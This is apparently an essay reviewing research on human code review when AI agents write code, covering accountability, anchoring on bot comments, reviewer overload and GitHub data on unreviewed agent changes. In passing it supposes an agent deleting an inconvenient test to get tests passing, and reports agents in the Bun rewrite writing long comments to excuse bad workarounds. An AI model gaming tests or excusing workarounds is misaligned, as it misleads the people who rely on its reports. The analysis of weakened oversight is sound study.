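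These experiments are more relevant to what Ana asks an agent to do than to how many bugs a reviewer will miss, which we can't estimate from them. If she tells an agent to get the tests passing by lunchtime, she sets a goal but leaves the method open. The agent could delete an inconvenient test without her suggesting it, and she may not ask whether it did. A colleague given the same instruction might object to deleting the test. But she could be just as vague with a colleague, and the findings on ordinary language are a reason not to assume that she would make worse requests of the agent.

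### When a language model takes the reviewer's place

Ana may also write more carefully because she expects a colleague to read her code. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) studied what makes engineers feel accountable for the quality of their code and what happens when a language model reviews it. In 16 interviews, they identified four motives: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code and a wish to protect their reputation.

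They then ran four focus groups, each with five or six engineers. Participants reviewed code as peers in the first hour and used a language model as the reviewer in the second. During the peer review, accountability moved from the individual to the group. The engineer who wrote the code had felt answerable for it while writing, and colleagues took on some of that responsibility once they began reviewing it. This is a counterexample to the idea that sharing responsibility always dilutes it. Reviewers who discuss a change and know they are jointly answerable for it differ from bystanders who each hope somebody else will act.

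The language model disrupted that exchange. Alami and colleagues conclude that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM", and the engineers also doubted that the model was reliable enough to be a review partner. The conclusion fits Bovens's definition of accountability. A model can prompt an author to justify the code, but it has no stake in the answer and can't impose consequences as a manager or a respected colleague can.

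Still, of the four motives (standards, integrity, pride and reputation), only reputation clearly depends on somebody else knowing what the engineer did. So replacing the reviewer with a model would probably weaken an author's sense of accountability but not remove it. The focus groups were small, and each one did the peer review first, so tiredness or boredom could have affected the second hour. They covered what people said and how they interacted, so they don't show that anyone's code got worse. The model also replaced the human reviewers in these sessions, whereas the bot worked alongside Ben at Ana's company. Ana still had a colleague to answer to, if she expected him to read the change.

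### How a visible comment steers the next reviewer

Ben saw the bot's comments before he made up his own mind. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports an experiment, run before the current AI tools, that tested whether an earlier comment distracts the next reviewer. Each of 85 developers received one of two code changes, each with three planted bugs, two of the same type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a previous reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many people found the other bug of that type and how many found the bug of the different type.

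| Bug left to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1: same type as the comment (a missing input value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1: a different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2: same type as the comment (an unusual case in the logic) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2: a different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

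Only the first row has a statistically significant difference. Reviewers don't usually check whether the input to a piece of code is missing, because they expect the code that supplies it to have checked. One comment was enough to remind them to check. Spadini and colleagues write that reviewers who saw it were 12 times more likely to find the second bug, but 12 is the odds ratio. Going by the percentages, they were about five times as likely.

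They had expected the comment to make people overlook the other type of bug, but found no significant evidence that it did. Comments may still be harmful. In the first change, the share who found the other bug was 15 percentage points lower among those who had seen the comment, and an experiment with only 38 people could easily have missed a real loss of that size. The researchers also excluded people who skipped or skimmed the code, the kind of reviewer we would most like to know about. They would have excluded Ben too if he left no comment during his four minutes.

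Participants in that experiment believed that the comment came from a person. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whole reviews attributed to a machine. In the study, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT, and others from a review that the researchers had written to identify every planted problem and presented as automatic.

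On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Many of those issues may have been right, so this figure alone doesn't show that the developers trusted it too much. Stronger evidence is that they concentrated on the places ChatGPT had flagged, while unaided reviewers commented on a much wider variety of places. The developers with ChatGPT's review also reported a larger number of minor problems than unaided reviewers did, but not a larger number of serious ones.

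Tufano and colleagues found that reviewers with ChatGPT's help caught no more serious problems than unaided reviewers, but they did not find that AI comments caused people to miss serious bugs. The aided reviewers also did not appear to relax. Even those with the ideal review took as long as people working alone, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. However, developers may be more careful when researchers are recording them.

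The programs were also short, at 75 to 528 lines, and needed no specialist knowledge, so a reviewer could follow the machine's comments and still have attention left for the rest of the code. When a reviewer has 14 files and a queue of other work, time spent on the bot's two comments is more likely to reduce the time spent on everything else. Testing this would require a larger change, a plausible bot that misses something important, and reviewers who don't feel watched, and it should use an AI reviewer more recent than the ChatGPT of 2024.

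### Reviewing code that a machine wrote

Other experiments have had no AI reviewer and have instead varied who appeared to have written the code. Rahman and colleagues summarise one by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

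That result favours a more ordinary explanation of Ben's approval than automation bias. He may have missed the payment key because 14 files are hard to understand, and he might also have missed it if a person had written the code.

In two smaller studies, people were more careful with work they knew or believed a machine had produced. In a study of 37 students, Huang and colleagues found that pull requests under a machine's name were accepted slightly less often, though the machine was an automated repair tool from before language models. Tang and colleagues asked 28 participants to check and repair generated code. Those who knew that a language model had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that developers could not reliably recognise machine-written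 code without being told.

So there is little evidence that the label "written by AI" makes reviewers less careful. But the label is only a small part of what Ben sees. He also sees the agent's fluent summary, perhaps some passing tests, and Ana's name on the request. He may distrust the agent but still trust that Ana has checked its work.

### What an AI reviewer can add

A careful human reviewer may be too high a standard for judging the bot. Ben was in a hurry, and a tired person at the end of a long queue may read almost nothing, while a bot checks the thirtieth pull request as thoroughly as the first.

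*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studied a neighbouring field, scientific peer review. It asked 45 expert scientists to assess AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several noticed that the AI had opened the papers' program code and found problems in the analysis. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have looked there, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were basically wrong. Their comments also show how hard it is to judge the AI's work independently. One expert thought an AI's criticism seemed correct but admitted to not having read all the code, and at least one checked the AI's point with another AI tool.

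Developers can find such help useful too. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish company: one presented an AI review at the start, and the other answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to have the review first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference may not make them most accurate, since seeing the machine's view first narrowed reviewers' attention in Tufano's experiment.

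A bot may be particularly useful where people hold back for social reasons. It has no reputation to lose and will comment on anyone's code, however senior the author. Ana can ask it a basic question without looking foolish. These advantages are plausible, though none of the experiments above measured them. However, engineers told Alami and colleagues that they took care over their code partly to protect their reputation, and Ana has less reason to prepare for a reviewer whose opinion doesn't matter to her.

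How many bugs an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the kind of bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one textbook mistake, such as a loop that stops one step early, in each of five short Python functions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, found all five every time it reviewed them. A later test used bugs that a reviewer could recognise only by knowing the business the code was for, and gave four models no written specification. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. The samples were tiny, and newer models may do better.

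One of the failures resembles the double charges at Ana's shop. A function used the wrong method to calculate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer commented instead on whether the data were in order and declared the implementation correct. A person who read only that review would have had a sensible comment to deal with and no reason to check the method. The bot's two comments could have drawn Ben's attention away from the payment key in the same way, if neither was about the key and he spent his four minutes on them.

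## The argument that approval outruns understanding

Ben may have relied on Ana or the bot, but he may also have had more code to approve than anyone could read in the time available. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues more generally that once agents produce changes faster than people can understand them, people will keep approving changes but nobody will be in a position to take responsibility for them. The paper makes a convincing case about overload but a less convincing one that understanding fails all at once, and it barely discusses the person who asked for the code.

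### Authority without capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar define authority and capacity in relation to a single decision, such as merging a change. People have authority if they have the formal right to put the decision into effect and the organisation recognises them as the decision-makers, whether or not they understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what went into the decision, what it changes and how it could plausibly go wrong, well enough to answer for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the code itself, so even an expert can lack it on a busy day.

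A responsibility vacuum exists when someone or something took a decision and nobody had both authority and capacity. For a decision *D*, and any person or other entity *E*:

Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

The right-hand side means that *D* happened and no *E* had both, so one person with both is enough to prevent a vacuum. At the shop, that could have been Ben, who approved the change, or Ana, who pressed the merge button. The definition also concerns what people could have understood. If Ben had a free afternoon and still spent only four minutes on 14 files, that would be ordinary carelessness, because he had the capacity and didn't use it.

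The argument then compares *G*, the number of decisions needing approval that arrive in a given period, with *H*, the number a person can properly check in that time. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand every decision. As *G* rises above *H*, the time for each decision shrinks, and when *G* exceeds *τH*, where *τ* is some threshold, there is too little time per decision for anyone to understand it. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a phase transition, meaning that checking stops working altogether instead of getting gradually worse. In the "ritual review" that remains, the reviewer still clicks approve or reject, but the choice no longer depends on understanding, and the record looks the same as if it did.

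They don't estimate *τ*, which they expect to vary with the complexity of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and the tools. They need only its existence, because a company can always run more agents until *G* is large enough. The conclusion depends on five conditions:

1. Agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed human capacity to check them.
2. A person must formally approve the decisions, for example by recording "looks good to me".
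3. Nobody has the job of owning a whole batch of decisions.
4. The organisation puts more pressure on people to be fast than to check deeply.
5. The organisation assigns authority decision by decision, and not for a batch or a system.

The argument also covers only decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar include merging and deploying among these. Teams can often reverse both, but restoring the previous version of the payment service would not return customers' money.

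The argument's most surprising claim is that adding automated checks makes the responsibility vacuum worse. Green ticks take a second to read and 14 files might take an hour, so a reviewer who is short of time will look at the ticks instead. More checks reassure the reviewer without adding any time to read the code. Over the months, reviewers also lose the habit of reading the code and become less able to understand it when they try.

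In a postmortem at the shop, Ben might say that every check had passed. Whoever maintains the checks would say that nobody had asked for a test of lost confirmations, and Ana would say that the agent had reported the job finished. Although all three followed the process, none of them would be able to explain the new payment key.

Romanchuk and Bondar took no measurements, and their examples of agent software are schematic. They hold that their conclusion follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical support. The logic is mostly sound, since people who must approve more than they can understand will approve some things they don't understand. But we would need evidence from real teams to know whether they are in that position and what they do once they are.

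### What the growth in code does to a reviewer

In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that in one year the lines of significant code per change landed by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

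Multiplying the two growth figures (2.059 × 1.51) gives about 3.1 times as much code per developer. This assumes that both figures describe the same changes and that lines per change is a mean. The first figure covers only changes that people landed, while the second may cover others. If the others are mostly small automated edits, 3.1 is too high.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that developers spend an average of six hours a week on reviews. Suppose Ben has that much time, receives ten changes a week and needs half an hour to understand each one. *G* is 10 and *H* is 12, so he can keep up. After a year of growth like Meta's, he receives about 15 changes a week, which raises *G* to 15. Each change is also roughly twice as long. If reading time grows with length, each now takes about an hour, and *H* falls to about six. Ben needs more than 15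 hours a week for reviews but still has only six. In this example the extra length does more harm than the extra changes, so a team could help Ben considerably by keeping changes small, even if it merged just as many.

Meta's figures are good evidence that reviewers were overloaded, but not that they approved changes as a formality. Adams and colleagues found thousands of changes waiting for review in some large groups, and such queues would have been unlikely if reviewers had been approving everything unread. Too much code can lead to long waits or to shallow approvals, and the outcome probably depends on how hard a team's managers push for speed. Meta responded by letting software approve some low-risk changes.

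A more extreme case is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Anthropic's Claude translated it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, with about 64 copies working at once at the peak. The change he merged added 1,009,272 lines.

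A large study of code review at Cisco, published by CMCrossroads, advised reviewers to stay below 500 lines an hour. At that rate, reading a text the length of the original program would take 1,071 hours, or 134 eight-hour days. The lines that Sumner merged would take 2,019 hours, about a working year, whereas eleven days contain only 264 hours. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, favour 200 lines an hour or less. At 200, the merged lines would take about two and a half working years. Formal inspections, in which a group prepares separately and then meets to go through the code, are slower still. The University of Washington's *Inspection rate* gives an estimate of about 40 person-years for a million lines.

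A mechanical translation may be quicker to check than new code, since the reviewer already knows what each part should do. Even so, Sumner could not have read it all at anything like these speeds, and he doesn't claim to have. He read "a lot of the code" beside the original, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and made sure the tests were really running.

By July, Sumner and his colleagues had fixed all 19 bugs they knew the translation had introduced. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, and users may still find more bugs. But the numbers are evidence that a team can keep a program of this size under control without anyone reading every line.

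### What approval meant before agents

Romanchuk and Bondar start from a time when volumes were low and an approval reflected real understanding. Research from before coding agents suggests that the approval system worked less well than they describe.

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code, named by 44% of managers and 44% of programmers. Yet only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and 91% of the programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Some admitted that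 outside their own code they looked only for obvious bugs.

Two years later Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, reported that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about maintainability. The Microsoft studies show that reviewers comment mostly on things other than defects. Their percentages can't show how many bugs reviewers miss, though people often cite them as if they did. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that a share of comments is not a detection rate. If every review had four comments and each had an independent 15% chance of concerning a defect, nearly half of all reviews would point out at least one.

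Google's reviews were lighter still. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) drew on 12 interviews, 44 survey responses and the logs of nine million changes. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) summarises it as finding that more than 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments. Developers committed 70% of changes within a day of sending them out. *How Google takes the pain out of code reviews*, by Engineer's Codex, quotes the finding that most changes were small and drew no comment beyond permission to commit. A small, clear change may need no comment, so silence is weak evidence of carelessness, but it isn't evidence of understanding either. Google's engineering book describes approval as consent, and as a permissions "bit" that allows the change to go in.

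Careful review may still have been useful. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after each of four releases from three open-source projects. After controlling for each component's size, complexity, recent changes and earlier defects, they found that components whose reviews had little participation, for instance because someone approved changes without discussing them, had up to five more defects than expected. The share of changes reviewed mattered less. Low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects, and coverage helped significantly to explain defects in only two of the four releases. These are correlations, and reviewers may discuss code more in projects or components that are better run for other reasons. Still, the results fit the view that the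 effort reviewers put in matters more than whether they approve a change.

Farrag and Saber conclude that the gap between what an approval records and what the approver understood existed before agents. But when a person wrote 14 files by hand, that person normally understood most of them and could often merge them after a colleague's approval. The author then had both authority and capacity, so there was no vacuum by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, even if the reviewer had read nothing. An agent can remove that protection even if it writes only one change a week.

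In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with agents, one participant "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", accepted the code and ran the tests. Another accepted generated code because doing the work independently would have taken too long. The paper concludes that giving a person final approval does not by itself make that person meaningfully responsible. The participants' accounts come from interviews, so they don't show how common this behaviour is. Still, the first participant lacked knowledge that a shorter queue of changes to review would not by itself have supplied.

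### How sharply review gets worse

If Romanchuk and Bondar are right about the phase transition, understanding collapses at a threshold, and a team far beyond it gains nothing from a slightly lighter load. Every reduction would help if understanding declined gradually instead.

They have a point about a single change. Someone who has followed the payment key through half of the files may not know whether customers will pay twice. But a reviewer with too many changes doesn't have to give each one equal time. Ben could spend his six hours reading six changes properly and approve the other nine after a glance. Entropic Thoughts suggests something similar when each developer produces more than about 300 lines a day, with reviewers reading the most important 300 and leaving the rest unreviewed. The weakness is that somebody has to know which lines are important. Ana's request to raise a retry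 limit sounded trivial, so Ben would probably have only glanced at it.

The measurements don't settle how sharp the decline is. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors judged a smaller share of comments useful as the number of files in a review grew, but that the drop became noticeable only at 20 files. Ana's 14 files would have been below that point. The Cisco study found that reviewers caught fewer defects per line as the amount of code grew, and it recommended a limit of 200 lines, with 400 as the maximum. Mike Conley, a software developer who summarised the study, reports that reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects, and that above 450 lines an hour, the number found per line was below average in 87% of cases.

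The apparent sharp drop between 400 and 450 lines an hour may not be real, since a gradual decline would also put most fast reviews below the average. Some of the fast reviews may have been good, because code with few bugs is quick to read and gives a reviewer little to find. The Microsoft and Cisco numbers measure comments and defects, which are only rough signs of whether anyone understood the change.

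*H* is not fixed either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that checking has to take less effort than uncritical acceptance, and reports that people engaged more when checking was easier or when the consequences of a mistake stood out. A reviewer who could see at a glance that the payment key had changed would need far less than an hour. Romanchuk and Bondar anticipate this objection, arguing that better tools only move the threshold because agents can always produce more. That is true in principle, but an online shop needs only a limited number of changes, and its managers decide how many agents to run. The vacuum is therefore not inevitable if they are willing to slow down.

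### Whether tests can replace reading

The claim that more checks make matters worse conflates the software's correctness with the reviewer's understanding, and a check can improve correctness while reducing understanding. Suppose the shop adds a test that simulates a lost confirmation. The test fails on the agent's change, Ana has the key corrected, and no customer pays twice. Ben understands the code no better than before, and if the extra green tick encourages him to skim, he understands it less. His approval means less even though the software has improved. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that checks improve correctness. Their complaint is about responsibility, and a team that mainly wants fewer failures could reasonably add the test anyway.

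The tick also might not make Ben skim. If a test rules out one kind of failure, he might use the time he saves to look for others. The cockpit experiments give some reason to doubt this, since students with an automated aid did no better at their other task than students without one. A direct test in software would give reviewers similar changes with few or many checks, then compare how long they spend in the code and what they can explain afterwards.

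Bun was unusually well suited to testing. Its tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program, so they worked on both, and on one platform they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The old program also defined correct behavior, which the agents had to reproduce in the new one. Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. Ana's change had nothing comparable to check it against, because the shop had never written down what should happen when a confirmation goes missing.

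Even so, the tests missed 19 faults. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a single line both carried out a step and checked that it had worked. The Rust version omits such checks from the program that users receive, so the step ran only in the version that developers use for debugging. A person comparing the two languages line by line could easily have missed this too, so these faults do little to show that reading code works better than testing it.

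Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further, arguing that people should stop reviewing most changes. He agrees with Romanchuk and Bondar that human review of agents' code becomes a rubber stamp and can't keep pace. He proposes that an independent agent review the code and that people step in when that agent is uncertain or the risk is high. Monperrus offers an argument but no new data. To support his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' work in practice, he cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates these agents. He also concedes that the reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the one that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models. That could well catch more bugs, but it wouldn't help anyone at the shop explain the payment key, which is why Monperrus keeps human approval where the law requires a named person to be accountable.

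### Approving more than one change at a time

Several of the five conditions concern how a company arranges its approvals, which Romanchuk and Bondar agree it can change. They offer companies three choices: produce fewer changes, make someone responsible for a batch or a whole system, or let the automated system decide, with the company liable for the results. They admit that the last choice makes the vacuum official without removing it.

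Bun's translation from Zig to Rust shows how one person can take responsibility for a batch of changes. Agents made more than 6,000 commits, and Sumner made one decision about the whole batch instead of being asked to approve each commit. Before deciding, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map to Rust, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When agents began writing long comments to excuse bad workarounds, he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He had also written the first version of Bun himself. He could not explain every line of the translation, but he knew what the program was for, how the agents were translating it and where that was likely to go wrong.

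It is debatable whether this amounts to capacity in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense, because they require a justified model of the decision but don't specify how detailed it must be. It is certainly more than Ben had. When Sumner merged the new version, he was confident enough to commit to it but not yet to publish it as a numbered release.

Making one person responsible for a batch of changes works well when the changes are alike. If one rule is applied to 1,448 files, one owner can check the rule and sample the results. But a week's work at the shop might include a payment limit, a new font and a change to how customers log in, and someone who approved all three as a batch would have to understand each one separately. If that person doesn't know how the process tends to fail, a more senior employee is now approving work without understanding it.

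### Reviewers who can't keep up and authors who don't check

Greiler's *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* distinguishes two failures: reviewers can have too much to read, or they can receive work that its author should have checked first. Greiler co-wrote the 2015 Microsoft paper and now advises companies on code review.

She calls the first "code review surrender". Reviewers still think review is worthwhile but can't keep up, so they let changes wait, approve them after a superficial look or skip the review. This can happen even on a conscientious team where authors check their agents' work carefully, because reviewers still need time to understand good code.

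The figures Greiler collects are closer to evidence of ritual review than Meta's are. Salesforce reported that its volume of code had grown by about 30% and that changes regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, yet the time spent reviewing the largest ones had levelled off or fallen. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed data from 22,000 developers and found that with higher AI adoption, merges without any review rose by about 31%. Greiler warns that most of these numbers come from companies with something to sell. Merges without review also aren't ritual approvals, because nobody claimed to have reviewed the code.

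The second failure she describes is "code review exploitation". The author has not checked the change, or has given no sign of checking it, and the reviewer feels like the first person to think seriously about it. An engineering manager told her that reviewers can no longer assume the author has engaged with the problem. Authors can do this unintentionally, since they may be overwhelmed too or lack the experience to judge the agent's output.

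The distinction matters for Ana and Ben because a quieter week would fix surrender but might not reduce exploitation. If Ana never reads what her agent writes, Ben will have to do her checking as well as his own, whether he receives two changes a week or twenty. He might do it and resent it, or he might not realise that she had skipped it. Even when neither is busy, Ana could leave the reading to Ben because he is the reviewer, while Ben skims because he thinks she must have read it.

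Greiler also thinks that exploitation can make surrender more likely, because reviewers withdraw from work that feels unfair or endless. Her evidence comes from her consulting work, correspondence and developers' online posts, so it supports the distinction better than it supports any estimate of how often either failure occurs. But it suggests that a team could try having authors show reviewers what they had understood, chosen and verified before asking for a review. A ticked box or an agent-written summary would not count, because Ana can supply either without opening a file.

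### Three explanations for a careless approval

Shared responsibility, reliance on the machine and overload could each explain Ben's four-minute review. The shop could find out which by changing one thing at a time, and the simplest place to start is a quiet week. If Ben reads carefully when he has only two changes to review, overload was probably the main problem. If he still skims, the shop could test for shared responsibility by telling him that Ana hasn't read the code, or for reliance on the machine by hiding the bot's comments until he has finished his own reading.

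The explanations can also combine. Romanchuk and Bondar treat relying on green ticks as something people do when they run out of time. If so, a quiet week would reduce that reliance too. The table therefore shows what each explanation predicts when it acts alone. These predictions follow from the definitions and from the experiments on bystanders and automated aids, but they still need to be tested together in a software team.

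| Explanation | If reviewers change | If tools change | If workload falls | Remedy most likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared responsibility: Ben assumes that Ana or a colleague has read the code | He reads more when he knows that he is the only one checking, and less when the team adds a second approver | Removing the bot makes little difference | He still skims | Agree who reads which part, and have Ana show what she checked |
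| Reliance on the machine: Ben takes the bot's silence or the passing tests as proof | A second approver who sees the same bot adds little | He reads more if he sees the bot's comments only after his own review | He still skims wherever the bot found nothing | Have him review the code before he sees the machine's verdict |
| Overload: Ben has more to read than time allows | A colleague who takes half the queue helps, but a rule that both must approve everything does not | A tool helps if it shortens the work of understanding a change | He reads more carefully | Send him fewer or smaller changes, or give him more time to review them |

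## Who reviews the changes that agents write

Researchers who study public projects can't experiment on a team as Ana's shop could, but they have examined tens of thousands of changes that agents wrote. Their best-known result is that 84% of these changes show no sign of a human reviewer. In the projects that allow a comparison, human-written changes lacked a human reviewer almost as often, so the 84% figure doesn't prove that people stop reviewing code when an agent writes it. The clearer difference is that the only person to look at an agent's change is often the one who asked for it.

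### What counts as human review

GitHub records comments, formal approvals and merges, each attached to an account, but not whether anyone read the code. Researchers therefore have to decide which of these recorded actions to count as review.

At the shop, the bot left two comments and Ben approved without writing anything. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) would class that change as reviewed only by an AI. The study counts comments but not silent approvals, because the researchers couldn't distinguish a silent approval from no review. But if Ana had posted a comment telling the agent to fix a failing test, they would have counted a person as taking part, even if she had never opened a file.

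Ana is hard to classify in any study of this kind. Her comments look like a colleague's review if the agent opens the pull request from its own account, but if she opens it from hers, she is the author and is checking her own work when she reads it.

Most of the research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596, mostly from May to July 2025, in 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

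Studies of the same data can get different results depending on how they define review. Duma and colleagues found human participation in 5,350 of the 33,596 changes. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, kept only closed changes with a human comment, from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, and still had 9,799. Their narrower selection can't contain more human-reviewed changes than the larger set, so the two teams must have counted different things. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, sorted 25,264 AIDev changes into five patterns, each with at least one human reviewer. They count people who only merged or closed a change as participants.

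### Where the 84% comes from

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 20,621 of the 33,596 agent-written changes, and only AI reviewers for another 7,625. Together these make 28,246 changes, or 84%. They then looked at the projects for which they also had human-written changes. From this comparison group, they first removed 1,044 changes that bots or agents had actually written.

| Who reviewed | Agent-written, all projects (33,596) | Agent-written, shared projects (9,616) | Human-written, shared projects (5,574) |
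|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared projects, people reviewed 2,896 of the 9,616 agent-written changes (30.1%), 552 of them without an AI and 2,344 alongside one. They reviewed 1,718 of the 5,574 human-written changes (30.8%), 920 of them without an AI and 798 alongside one.

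The rest of the 84% comes from projects with no human-written changes to compare. Subtracting the shared projects leaves 23,980 agent-written changes, and people took part in reviewing 2,454 (10%) of them. Members of these projects may ignore what agents write, or they may rarely comment on anything. The 84% is a poor measure of how agents affect review because it is consistent with either explanation.

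An earlier comparison found the opposite. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, found no explicit review for 75.3% of human-written changes and 58.2% of agent-written ones.

People alone reviewed 5.7% of agent-written changes, compared with 16.5% of human-written ones. Part of that gap may come from how reviews are recorded. If a person comments on an agent's change and the agent replies, the record shows both a person and an AI taking part.

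In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written ones. Excluding those commands and routine messages to automated checks, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent-written change (4,164 comments on 9,616 changes) and 0.74 per human-written change (4,128 on 5,574). So although people took part about as often in agent-written changes, they wrote considerably fewer comments that could have evaluated them.

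Some of this difference may come from how reviewers phrase their comments. A reviewer who spots the faulty payment key might explain the problem to a colleague but simply tell an agent to fix it. Duma and colleagues would class only the explanation as review, although the reviewer found the bug both times. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and some of the "human-written" changes may contain unlabelled AI code.

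### Changes from people new to the code

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) built a larger comparison group by adding 174,567 human-written changes from the same projects and period to AIDev. They used each project's version history to identify who had written the code that existed just before the first AI-assisted change. They then counted how many changes were merged without a comment or review from any person other than the one who opened the pull request.

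| Person who opened the change | Merged without outside feedback, with AI | Merged without outside feedback, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top half of code owners | 61% of 4,953 | 15% of 54,261 |
| Among the bottom half of code owners | 58% of 692 | 23% of 5,385 |
| Owned no code in the project | 87% of 13,618 | 23% of 80,396 |

The rate for people who owned no code was 87%. The abstract gives it as about 80%, which is close to the rate for all three AI-assisted groups together (79%).

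Gao and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the human pattern, which is true of the amount of feedback. People who owned no code received the most comments and reviews when they worked without AI, and the fewest when they worked with it. But in both cases they were more likely than the top owners to receive no feedback at all, though how often this happened changed with AI.

This could be worrying, because people new to a codebase know least about what an agent might break in it, but some of these "newcomers" may not be new. Gao and colleagues measured ownership just before a project's first AI-assisted change, so someone who owned no code then but has since written half of it still counts as owning none. They also didn't link usernames that belong to the same person. Projects merged the newcomers' AI-assisted changes after an average of 0.18 days, or about four hours, compared with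 3.68 days for changes by people who owned no code and worked without AI. An outside contributor normally has to wait for someone with permission to merge, so many of the fast merges may have come from maintainers working with an agent.

Another reason for caution is that the requester's comments count as outside feedback when the agent's account opens the pull request, but not when the requester opens it. Projects merged 4,751 changes that agents opened from their own accounts, and only 83 of these, or 1.7%, had no outside feedback. If people stopped looking because an agent wrote the code, these changes should have received the least attention. But because of the difference in counting, people could have checked equally carefully in both cases and still produced the 1.7% and the 87%.

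### Small projects, easy tasks and missing records

A project with one developer has no second reviewer, whoever writes the code. Raida and Hou studied 2,361 projects, of which 343 had five or fewer contributors. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, these small projects averaged 50.2 agent-written changes each, which comes to about 17,200 changes, or roughly two thirds of the sample. A few very active projects raise the average, and in the sample that *VeeReview* scored, a single project supplied 24.8% of the changes. Totals across AIDev therefore reflect the habits of a few heavy users more than a typical project's.

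Raida and Hou found that one developer handled both the review and the corrections for 78.9% of the changes. Reviews by several people were uncommon in projects of every size. Raida told Help Net Security that projects merged 81.2% of the changes one person handled and 80.3% of those several people handled. The similar rates don't show that one reviewer is enough, because the data don't cover what happened after merging. The type of work also differed, with new features most common among changes one person handled and fixes most common among those several people handled.

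In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,000 public projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes, and traced the history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. They calculated rates for each project before averaging them, to keep heavy users from dominating the averages.

| People in the review thread | Agent-written | Human-written |
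|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or requester | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
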